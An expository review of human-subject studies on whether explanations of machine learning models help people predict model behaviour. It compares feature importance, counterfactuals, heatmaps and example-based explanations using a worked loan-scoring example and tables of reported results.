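# Which Explanations Help People Understand a Model: Counterfactuals, Feature Importance, Concepts and Examples Compared

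## What it means to understand a model, and how it is measured

Explainable AI (XAI) is machine learning research into methods for showing people why a model produced a particular output. Researchers mostly judge these methods by computation alone, for instance by deleting the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) report that about 20 percent of evaluations involve human subjects, and they found 97 papers with such studies in five years of the leading conferences.

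The relevant experiments test whether people who have seen an explanation can correctly say what a model does, and whether they do so better than people who saw only its inputs and outputs. This comparison is essential because people can learn a lot about a model just by watching it work.

### A small loan model

A made-up lender scores each applicant with one formula:

s = 0.5 · income − 0.8 · debt + 0.3 · years in job

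Income and debt are in tens of thousands. The model outputs "approve" when s is at least 0 and "refuse" otherwise. Machine learning researchers use the term "logit" for a raw score like s, before it becomes a class or a probability.

One applicant earns 40,000, owes 40,000 and has held her job for two years. Her score is 2.0 − 3.2 + 0.6 = −0.6, so the output is "refuse". The average applicant earns 50,000, owes 30,000 and has held their job for four years, which gives 2.5 − 2.4 + 1.2 = 1.3, a clear "approve". A reader can check every answer from the loan formula by hand, but many of the models in the experiments are neural networks, whose rules nobody can read this way.

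### Three tests of what a person knows

Write M for the model, x for an input, M(x) for the model's output and e for an explanation.

In forward simulation, a person sees x and predicts M(x). *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed this test and specified that the correct answer is the model's output, whether or not that output is right. For example, a person might be told that an applicant earns 60,000, owes 50,000 and has three years in the job, and then be asked for the loan model's output. The score is 3.0 − 4.0 + 0.9 = −0.1, so the correct answer is "refuse", even if the applicant would have repaid the loan.

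In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input x and the model's output M(x), then predicts M(x′) for a changed input x′. For example, a participant might be asked what the model would output for the refused applicant if she paid off 10,000 of her debt and nothing else changed. Her score would become 2.0 − 2.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, so the output would change to "approve". Doshi-Velez and Kim originally had people find a change that would alter the output, and some experimenters still do. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, told participants to "select one attribute and change it as little as possible" until the output changed. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had participants predict the output for a ready-made edit, because that is easier to run at scale.

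In a relevance judgement, which is coarser, the person says whether M relies on each attribute of the input, and the experimenter compares the answer with what happens to M(x) when only that attribute changes. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, asked "How relevant is <attribute> for the system?" about five attributes of an image. The possible answers were "relevant" and "irrelevant".

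Forward simulation requires more than a relevance judgement. Someone could correctly name income, debt and years in the job as the features the loan model uses and still get the applicant at −0.1 wrong, because that prediction depends on the size of the weights. But forward simulation can also be so hard that nearly everyone fails, and then it can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Sixt and colleagues avoided it because predicting an image network's output is so difficult that participants in earlier work had low accuracy whatever they were shown.

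Forward simulation scores are also easy to inflate by accident. Some explanations include the model's predicted probability, so people who are tested on the same cases they saw explained can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. If the model is usually right, a person who knows nothing about it can also score well by guessing the true label. To prevent this, they used test cases with equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each class, so that guessing the true label does no better than chance.

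### Feeling, trust and good decisions

All three tests measure objective understanding by scoring what a person says or predicts about a model against the model's actual behaviour. Subjective understanding is how well a person feels they understand the model. Researchers measure it with ratings, such as agreement with the statement "I understand this decision algorithm".

Ratings are much easier to collect than tests of how well people predict a model's output, but high ratings often don't go with accurate predictions. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, a range that includes zero.

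Some people can believe they understand a model even when its explanations barely help them predict its decisions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves, with highlighting over the part of the curve that supposedly drove the decision. The experimenters shifted the highlighting away from the true region by different amounts. In the group with the largest shift, participants predicted 52.5 percent of the decisions correctly, where guessing gives 50, yet 37 percent of them agreed that they understood how the AI works. With fully correct highlighting, accuracy was 69 percent and 59 percent agreed. Rong and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people rated their own understanding lower after experimenters made them apply what they thought they had understood.

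Objective understanding also involves more than one ability. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 23 of the participants who saw fully correct highlighting predicted at least 80 percent of the decisions, but only 12 of them could name the pattern that separated the classes. The others may have learned to use the highlighting without learning the rule, or learned the rule but failed to put it into words. Researchers can't distinguish between these two cases from a short written answer.

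Trust is separate from understanding. A loan officer who knows a model's formula by heart has perfect objective understanding of it, but could still distrust it because they think it is a terrible way to lend money. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) lists understanding, awareness of the model's uncertainty, and well-calibrated trust as three separate things a good explanation should provide.

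The accuracy of decisions that people make with AI help is the measure most easily confused with understanding. For the loan officer, it would be the share of applicants she assesses correctly, judged by whether they repay. She could do well by copying a good model without understanding it. Consistent with this, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that seeing an AI's prediction tended to improve people's decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation helped further.

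Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a theoretical reason to expect such a gap. They distinguish between knowing the true answer for a case, knowing the model's answer, and knowing whether the two differ. Most explanations come from the model alone, so they can help people understand the model's answer. Chen and colleagues prove, within a formal framework of human understanding, that explanations can't improve a person's grasp of the true answer or of the model's errors unless the person brings some knowledge of the task. For example, an explanation might show that two years in the job counted against a loan applicant, but whether that is a mistake depends on facts about the applicant and about lending that the explanation doesn't contain.

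If better decisions are the goal, why measure understanding at all? Baer and colleagues treat prediction as a minimal requirement: an explanation that can't help people anticipate the model in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. *CoAX* (2026), a paper on modelling how people reason with explanations, similarly treats understanding of the AI's predictions as a prerequisite for effective teamwork. I think both are right about failures, roughly speaking, but success on a simulation test proves less.</thinking> 

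In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that results from asking people to guess an AI's decision did not predict results when people made their own decisions. The reason, they point out, is that a question like "What will the AI decide?" forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decisions can ignore it.

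### Five kinds of explanation

- Feature importance gives each input feature a score for its influence on a prediction, or on the model as a whole. For the refused applicant it would show debt as the largest influence towards "refuse".
- A heatmap is feature importance for images or time series, shown as highlighted regions. It marks where the influential part of the input lies, and the viewer has to work out what about that part mattered.
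- A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different prediction. Fernández-Loría (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, adds that the set of changes should contain nothing superfluous, so that changing only some of the items would leave the decision as it was.
- A concept explanation ties a prediction to patterns inside the network, each shown by typical images, highlighted regions or a name. It might, for example, link the prediction "zebra" to a pattern that responds to stripes.
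- An example-based explanation shows real cases, such as the nearest neighbours of the input or typical members of a class, known as prototypes. In the loan experiment of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants saw the three most similar past requests with the AI's prediction for each, and highlighting on the values that differed.

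Counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual simulation. A counterfactual explanation is something a person sees, while counterfactual simulation is a question the person answers. An experimenter can use that question to test any of the five kinds of explanation.

### What an explanation has to beat

An accuracy of 70 percent is hard to interpret unless we know how accurate people are without the explanation. Experimenters therefore compare the explanation with a control condition. Rong and colleagues warn against comparing explanation methods only with each other, because one will score highest even if none of them helps.

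The simplest control is to show people no explanation, which Wang and Yin did alongside testing four types of explanation. A random explanation, such as a heatmap over arbitrary regions, is a stricter control because it gives people just as much to look at. If a real heatmap helps people more than a random one, the gain comes from what it shows about the model, not from the extra time or attention any picture would attract.

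Neither control accounts for the extra examples of the model's behaviour that many explanations show. Three neighbouring loan requests with their predictions are three more observations of the model, and a counterfactual explanation adds one more. Someone who has seen these examples may well do better than someone who has seen none, but a plain list of past applicants and decisions might have helped just as much, and anyone who can run the model can make such a list without an explanation method.

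Hase and Bansal built this into their forward test. Participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and answered questions about new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and answered the questions again. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a compact notation for the same idea in counterfactual simulation. With P for whoever makes the prediction, the two answers are

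without the explanation: P(x, M(x), x′)

with the explanation: P(x, M(x), e, x′)

and the gain in accuracy is the effect of e. One weakness of asking the same people twice is that a second look at the material might help a little by itself.

For images, Sixt and colleagues used a display of the model's outputs as a control, which they called the image-grid baseline. The grid shows 50 example images in five columns, sorted by the model's logit from "very certain" of one class, through "unsure", to "very certain" of the other. It comes with no further explanation, and the number of images was the same across conditions. Sixt and colleagues argue that people would reasonably inspect outputs this way anyway, and they point to Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which users discovered favoured white people over people of colour. Beating the grid is a much harder test than beating nothing, because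 it shows that the explanation gave people information they could not easily see in the outputs.

### Separate groups and uncertain differences

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition. Slightly more than 55 percent of the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed use this design. It suits tests of understanding because a participant who learned from a counterfactual that debt matters would still know it when shown a second explanation. The drawback is that people differ a great deal, so studies need large groups to average out those differences.

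Experimenters then check whether the difference between groups is statistically significant. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions had the same effect. A difference is usually called significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A p-value above this threshold means that the experiment did not detect a difference, but there may still be one that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect.

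Baer and colleagues handled this unusually carefully. They decided in advance that a drop of 10 percentage points in accuracy, or two more errors in 20 questions, would be large enough to matter, and they ran a further test of whether the data could rule out a drop that big. Two of their comparisons were not significant:

| Overlap of highlighting with the true region | Drop in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval for the drop | Conclusion |
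|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 | −1.7 to 14.8 | Inconclusive |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 | −3.2 to 7.0 | No meaningful difference |

An ordinary significance test would have found no significant difference in either comparison. Only the comparison between 70 and 55 percent supports the claim that the two groups did about equally well. For the comparison between 100 and 85 percent, the data are compatible with both no drop and a drop of almost 15 points.

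In the experiment by Sixt and colleagues, participants averaged 84.5 percent with counterfactual images and 80.8 percent with the image grid. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.441), so the experiment showed neither that counterfactuals worked better than the grid nor that the two were equal.

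## Feature importance for tables and text

Feature importance can be global, describing a whole model, or local, describing a single prediction. The two can differ for the same feature, and people seem to learn different things from them.

### Global rankings and local contributions

A global ranking orders features by how much they matter across many cases. One common way to compute it is to shuffle a single column of the data, so that every loan applicant gets someone else's debt, and record how much worse the model's predictions become. Repeating this for each column gives a list of features, starting with the one whose shuffling worsens the predictions most.

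The weights in the loan formula aren't enough to rank the features by importance, because they depend on the units. Measuring debt in thousands instead of tens of thousands would shrink its weight from 0.8 to 0.08 without changing any decisions.

A local contribution is the amount by which one feature moves one prediction away from a reference point, often the average case. For a linear model like the made-up lender's, it is the weight times the distance from the average:

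contribution of a feature = weight · (applicant's value − average value)

For the refused applicant, this gives:

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Debt (tens of thousands) | 4 | 3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Years in job | 2 | 4 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The contributions sum to −1.9, which is exactly the distance from the average applicant's score of 1.3 to her score of −0.6.

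Another applicant owes exactly 30,000, which is the average, so his debt contributes zero even though debt has a large weight in the formula. Someone who saw only his scores might conclude that the lender ignores debt, and would fail a relevance judgement. People need to see local scores for several different cases to get a fair picture of the model.

### Dividing the credit when features interact

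The calculation above works because the loan model adds up its features. Suppose the lender subtracts a further 1.0 from the score of anyone who owes more than 35,000 and has spent less than three years in their job. The refused applicant meets both conditions, so her score drops from −0.6 to −1.6. Neither her debt nor her short time in the job would have triggered the penalty alone, so it isn't obvious which of them to attribute the drop to.

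One could start from the average applicant and switch the features to her values one at a time. If debt changes before years in the job, debt lowers the score by 0.8 and years lower it by 1.6, because the penalty applies only once both have changed. If years change first, they lower the score by 0.6 and debt lowers it by 1.8.

The Shapley value, an idea from the branch of game theory that studies how to divide a joint payoff, resolves this by averaging over every possible order. For feature i out of n features, it is

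φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of features that have already switched to the applicant's values, v(S) is the model's score at that point, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the applicant's debt, the sum has four terms:

| Features already switched | Share of orders | Effect of switching debt |
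|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | −0.8 |
| Income | 1/6 | −0.8 |
| Years in job | 1/6 | −1.8 |
| Income and years in job | 1/3 | −1.8 |

The weighted average for debt is −1.3. The same calculation gives −1.1 for years in the job and −0.5 for income, so the penalty of 1.0 is split evenly between debt and years. The three values sum to −2.9, and adding that to 1.3 again gives the applicant's actual score. Shapley values always add up this way.

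SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies this idea to machine learning models. Its users must decide what "leaving out" a feature means. The example above used the average applicant's value, but a more common choice is to average the model's output over many values from the data. Text allows a simpler approach. To compute importance scores for one of their own methods, Hase and Bansal left out a word by setting its numerical representation in the network to zero. They could not do this with a table, because there is no meaningless value for someone's age, so they averaged over plausible values instead.

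The number of feature sets also doubles with every added feature. A table with 14 features has 16,384 sets, so SHAP software usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts that use the model's structure.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. For a film review, each copy has some of the words removed. LIME then fits a linear formula to the results, counting copies that resemble the original more heavily. The formula uses only a few features, and its weights are the explanation.

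On the original loan model, a fit to the raw score would return 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3, since the model is linear. With the extra penalty, the result depends on how much the altered copies differ from the applicant. If all of them owe more than 35,000 and have under three years in the job, every copy gets the penalty and the fitted weights stay the same. If the copies vary more widely, some don't get the penalty, and the fitted weight for debt becomes more negative than −0.8. Neither set of weights is wrong, but they would lead a reader to expect different behavior from the model.

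### What the applicant can and can't work out

The refused applicant can see from her contributions under the original formula that all three features counted against her compared with the average applicant, and that debt counted most. The contributions don't show how much she would have to change to be accepted. Her score is 0.6 below the threshold, so she could get the loan by paying off 7,500 of debt, earning 12,000 more, or staying in her job for another two years.

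She could work out a little more if the lender also disclosed her score and the threshold. Raising her income to the average would add back 0.5 and bring her score to −0.1, so she would still be refused. Reducing her debt to the average would be enough for approval. But to act on this, she would also need to know what the average applicant earns and owes.

*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) similarly argues that a candidate rejected by an automated hiring system may not know from a SHAP ranking what to do to get an interview, because feature importance explains a predicted score and not the decision.

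Contributions are more useful to someone who sees them for many cases. If two applicants' debts differ by 10,000, their debt contributions differ by 0.8, so a careful reader could eventually reconstruct the formula. Whether ordinary people learn anything like this from a few dozen cases is an empirical question.

### A task people know and a task they don't

Wang and Yin tested both forms of feature importance on two tasks. In one, 782 participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, 561 participants predicted whether the main tree species in an area was spruce or fir. Wang and Yin wanted tasks that differ in how much people think they know about them. Most people have some idea of what makes a person likely to reoffend, but far fewer have any idea of what makes an area likely to grow spruce, and 83 percent of participants in a pilot study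 reported such a difference in prior knowledge.

The experiment had five conditions. The control group saw the model's predictions with no explanation. The other groups also saw one of the following:

- a global ranking of the features, which Wang and Yin call "feature importance"
- local contributions to the prediction, which they call "feature contribution"
- the nearest neighbours of the case
- a counterfactual explanation

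Each participant worked through 32 cases, some where the model had high confidence and some where it had low confidence. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final one. An exit survey then tested their objective understanding. According to Chen and colleagues, participants guessed what the model would predict for a given profile, picked the feature with the most or least influence on its predictions, and specified how one feature affects the prediction.

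Before the test, people in the control group had seen the model's output on 32 cases, so "no explanation" was a stronger control than the name suggests. The global ranking condition had already shown people the answer to the question about the most influential feature, so they could have answered it correctly from memory without being able to predict what the model would do.

According to Rong and colleagues, both feature importance and counterfactuals improved objective understanding. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) summarise the same experiments as showing that explanations of individual predictions improved objective understanding, while explanations of the whole model improved people's ratings of their own understanding.

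The two summaries agree about counterfactuals, which explain individual predictions. They are also compatible on feature importance if Rong and colleagues use that term for the whole family of methods. Local contributions would then be the version that helped, and the global ranking would have made people feel better informed without a matching gain in what they could say about the model. Papantonis and Belle mention a similar split in a 2019 study by Dodge and colleagues on whether explanations help people detect unfair models. Local explanations were the most effective at exposing unfair differences between individuals, while global ones made people more confident that they had understood correctly.

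However, the benefits depended heavily on the task. Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognize its uncertainty and calibrate their trust in it. On the task people knew little about, many of the explanations achieved none of these goals. On the more familiar task, local contributions achieved more of them than the other explanations did, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people calibrate their trust.

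In *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), Wang and Yin extended the work to three experiments and two levels of model complexity, testing whether these results hold only for models simple enough for people to follow. Local contributions still satisfied more of the goals on the familiar task when the model was complex. Many explanations still satisfied none of the goals on the unfamiliar task.

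The theorem by Chen and colleagues can explain part of the failure. Calibrated trust depends on spotting the model's errors, which takes some knowledge of the task. Someone who knows nothing about forests can't tell whether it is reasonable for a model to give altitude so much weight. But the theorem sets no such limit on understanding the model's own answers, so it doesn't explain why understanding suffers too. One possible reason is that it is probably easier to remember that prior arrests raised a defendant's score than to remember the effect of an unfamiliar terrain measurement.

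Chen and colleagues also ran experiments that controlled how much participants could rely on their intuitions. Participants agreed with the model's predicted labels more often when they couldn't use their intuitions. When they could, they agreed more often if the explanation matched their intuitions. People on an unfamiliar task may therefore have less reason to study an explanation, since they would follow the model anyway.

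Papantonis and Belle object that the forest task is unrealistic, because nobody would deploy a model to advise people who have no intuition about the problem. They designed a task of intermediate difficulty, in which 112 participants predicted whether a person earns more than 100,000 dollars a year from eight attributes such as education and occupation. The 56 cases were split evenly among the four combinations of high or low human confidence and high or low model confidence. Showing people the model's uncertainty was enough to improve the accuracy of their decisions. Explanations significantly improved both objective and subjective understanding of the model. This fits with the idea that explanations can teach people about a model on tasks they have some intuition about, even when a confidence score is all they need to make better decisions.

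### The same methods on tables and on text

Every row of a table has the same columns, but two film reviews may share few important words. This difference could matter a great deal for feature importance, and Hase and Bansal's experiment is useful because it applied the same methods to both kinds of data. For the table, participants predicted whether a neural network would classify a person as earning more than 50,000 dollars. For text, they predicted whether another network would classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative.

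Hase and Bansal compared five methods:

- LIME showed five features with their weights, along with the sum of the weights and the predicted output.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model would very probably make the same prediction.
- Prototype showed the most similar typical case and up to six features that mattered for the similarity.
- Decision Boundary was a form of counterfactual explanation. It showed a series of edits that led from the input to a version with a different prediction.
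- Composite combined all four.

Prototype is harder to compare with the other methods because it is itself a neural network. It classifies each case by its similarity to prototypes it has learned, so its explanations describe that network and not the one that LIME explains. The networks were about equally accurate, but one may still have been easier to predict.

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 answers over 39 tests from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They required this background because the explanations involve probabilities and other quantitative ideas, so the results may not carry over to the general public.

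The table below shows how many percentage points participants' accuracy changed after they received explanations. The number after ± is half the width of the 95 percent confidence interval. The columns for text and tables combine results from both tests, forward and counterfactual simulation, and the columns for each test combine results from both kinds of data.

| Method | Text | Tables | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
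|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

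Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. LIME improved accuracy on tables (p = 0.014), and Prototype improved counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032). The intervals are wide, and the data are compatible with a gain from LIME on tables of 2.4 to 20.1 points. The data also don't show that LIME is better than Anchor or Decision Boundary on tables, since their intervals overlap a lot.

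I put only moderate weight on the two significant results. The table contains 20 comparisons, so a threshold of 0.05 would produce one significant result on average even if no method had any effect. With so few participants per method, the experiment could also easily have missed a five-point gain from the other methods.

A likely reason LIME might help on tables and not on text is that the weights carry over from one row to the next. A participant who has seen explanations for 16 people has seen several weights for education or marital status and can apply them to the seventeenth person. The weights learned from 16 reviews are less useful because they belong to words that mostly won't appear again.

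Memory probably also contributes to the difference between the tests. In forward simulation, participants could not look back at the explained examples while making predictions, and some said they found it hard to retain what they had learned. In counterfactual simulation, they could see the explanation of the original input while predicting the output for the edited one. Hase and Bansal suggest that this may be why Prototype helped only in counterfactual simulation.

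Participants' ratings were a poor guide to these results. On text, LIME received the highest average rating of the five methods, 4.78 out of 7, but its estimated gain in accuracy was only one percentage point. On tables, Composite received the second highest rating, 5.10, with an estimated gain of 0.3 percentage points. Combining several explanations seems to have impressed participants more without making the model noticeably easier to predict.

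Two of the film reviews show how word weights can succeed and fail. The model classified the first, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks". The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the positive words, which suggested that the prediction would stay positive, and it did. Participants who saw LIME or Prototype explanations gave five correct answers out of six, compared with three out of six before they saw the explanations.

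The second review describes "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The model also classified this one as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" became "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME's explanation included all three original words, each with a weight smaller than 0.04, next to a baseline of 0.91. Removing all three would therefore change LIME's estimate by less than 0.12, far too little to change the prediction. A participant who understood the explanation perfectly would have given the wrong answer, because the weights described what the original words contributed and the outcome depended on their replacements.

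### Feature importance in words, for language models

Language models produce text instead of a class or a score, and they can also write explanations of their own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) compared these explanations with feature attributions (importance scores for parts of the input) that the experimenters had turned into sentences. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, did the simulating, and no people took part in the test.

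The models being explained were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all small and open-weight. They answered questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which did not contain the answer. GPT-5-mini received one question, the model's answer to it, and a second question about the same passage. It predicted the model's answer to the second question, first without and then with an explanation of the first answer. There were 1,204 such pairs of questions. This is a loose version of counterfactual simulation, because the second question may be about a different part of the passage.

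The experimenters computed the attributions with a variant of SHAP that alters parts of the passage and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. They then inserted the highest-scoring sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another condition, a different language model rewrote the same evidence as fluent prose. For the self-generated rationales, each model either justified its answer afterwards or reasoned step by step before answering (chain of thought).

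The gains below are in percentage points of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sentence and word together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluent rewrite of the evidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

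The result for single words resembles the weak effect of LIME on text, and an example shows why. When a model was asked who patented a high-pressure engine in 1805, it answered "Arthur Woolf", and the most important word in the passage was "Arthur". This is unsurprising and doesn't help people predict the model's answer to another question.

The gain from sentences is harder to interpret. As a control, the experimenters gave GPT-5-mini a random sentence from the passage instead of the most important one. For Llama, random sentences produced a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most important ones. The choice of sentence clearly matters, but random sentences still produce about a quarter of the gain.

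A more serious problem is that the predictor receives the full input in the paper's general description, but the printed prompts contain the two questions and the first answer without the passage. If GPT-5-mini didn't see the passage, a sentence quoted from the passage would supply facts that might answer the second question directly. For instance, the sentence about Arthur Woolf also mentions that he invented a method in 1804. The fluent rewrite omits this, so it wouldn't help with a question about 1804. This could be one reason why rewriting the evidence removed most of the gain, though the experiment doesn't isolate it.

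Chain of thought raises the same concern. The experimenters gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage or the task, and a smaller part came from information specific to Llama.

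The size of the gains also depends on which model does the simulating. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's most important sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from chain of thought fell only to 17.9. In another check, the experimenters trained small "student" models to imitate the original models' answers, with or without explanations as extra training material. Only chain of thought consistently improved the students. The advantage of sentence attributions therefore seems much less robust than it did in the main results.

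It is unclear how well these results predict what a person would learn. GPT-5-mini had the explanation in its prompt for each prediction and could process a 36-word sentence 1,204 times without fatigue, whereas Hase and Bansal's students had trouble remembering what they had learned from 16 examples.

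## Heatmaps on images and time series

Photographs, like film reviews, don't have fixed features the way a table has columns. The same pixel may show part of an ear in one picture and grass in the next, so we can't infer its importance in one picture from its importance in another. Researchers therefore usually show the importance scores as a heatmap on top of the image.

### How to compute a heatmap

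Let F(x) be a network's logit for one class, such as "fox", and let xⱼ be the value of one pixel. The gradient ∂F/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel changes slightly. The simplest heatmap colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

For the loan formula, this method would give 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 for every applicant. It would miss the extra penalty for people with both high debt and a short time in their job, because a tiny change to the refused applicant's debt would not remove the penalty.

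Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered dots. SmoothGrad reduces this by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the gradients. Integrated Gradients instead adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline b, such as a black image, to the actual image:

score of pixel j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

With the average applicant as the baseline, this formula reproduces the contributions of the original loan model.

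Occlusion scores each part of an image without using gradients. It covers one patch, for instance with a grey square, and records how far the logit falls. It then moves the square along and repeats this until it has covered the whole image.

Grad-CAM uses the internal structure of convolutional neural networks, which run small pattern detectors across an image. In the last convolutional layer, each detector, or channel, produces a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives channel k a weight wₖ, which is the average gradient of the class logit over that channel's grid Aₖ. It then adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values:

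heat at position p = max(0, Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(p))

The weights depend on the class, so one photograph has a different map for each class. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) compares the map for a classifier's top prediction for a photograph with the maps for its second and third predictions.

### Where, but not what

A Grad-CAM heatmap can't separate colour from shape because Grad-CAM adds the weighted channels together at each location. Suppose two fox classifiers each have one channel that responds to reddish areas and one that responds to pointed shapes. The colour model gives the reddish channel a weight of 2 and the pointed channel a weight of 0, and the shape model reverses these weights. In a photograph of a red fox, both channels respond to the ear with a strength of 3, so the heat at the ear is 6 for both models.

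Occlusion has the same problem, since covering the ear removes both its colour and its shape. The two models' gradient maps might differ in individual pixels, but the viewer would still see a bright ear in both. The models would react differently to a grey animal with pointed ears, but a viewer could not predict this from the heatmaps.

In bird photographs, for example, heatmaps for different species usually highlight the head or upper body and look almost identical, although the species differ in form, texture and colour, according to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). In *From Images to 3D Shape Attributes* (2016), a heatmap for the attribute "roughness" left researchers unsure whether the network was responding to rough surfaces or to particular texture frequencies. Sixt and colleagues deliberately used images with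 overlapping attributes in their experiment.

Some properties, such as the darkness or blur of a whole photograph, aren't located in any particular group of pixels.

### Predicting an image network's output

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a forward simulation test with 64 people who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false detections. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps on the examples, but nobody saw a heatmap on the photograph they were making a prediction about.

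The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the network's output backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7 percent of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 percent for those without (p = 0.045). The data are compatible with a true gain of anywhere from almost zero to about 11 percentage points.

Even the higher figure is below the 71 percent that someone would have scored by always answering "yes", because the network detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in ten of the 14 photographs. Participants tended to assume that the network would be right. They predicted a correct result in 67.3 percent of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9 percent. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4 percent of the correct detections but only 46.9 percent of the false detections and 36.7 percent of the misses.

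The heatmaps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9 percent of the features they named were things a heatmap could highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6 percent without. People without heatmaps more often mentioned background and colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may lead people to neglect properties such as contrast, which matter to the network but have no location. The maps were also of little use for misses, where they usually highlighted very little. A heatmap cannot mark something absent, such as a horse's legs that are out of the frame, even when a person can see that it is missing.

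A much larger experiment suggests that the benefit depends on the task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six heatmap methods with 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for seven new images, and repeated this twice with new examples. The heatmaps appeared only during the study phases, but participants could look back at the examples during the tests. One control group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas without using the model.

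The three tasks were quite different:

- In the husky and wolf task, the model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- In the leaf task, the model distinguished two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by the shape of the leaf.
- In the fox task, the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the examples were errors.

The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests, in percent. Bold marks a significant improvement over no heatmap.

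| Condition | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | **84.8** | 60.0 |
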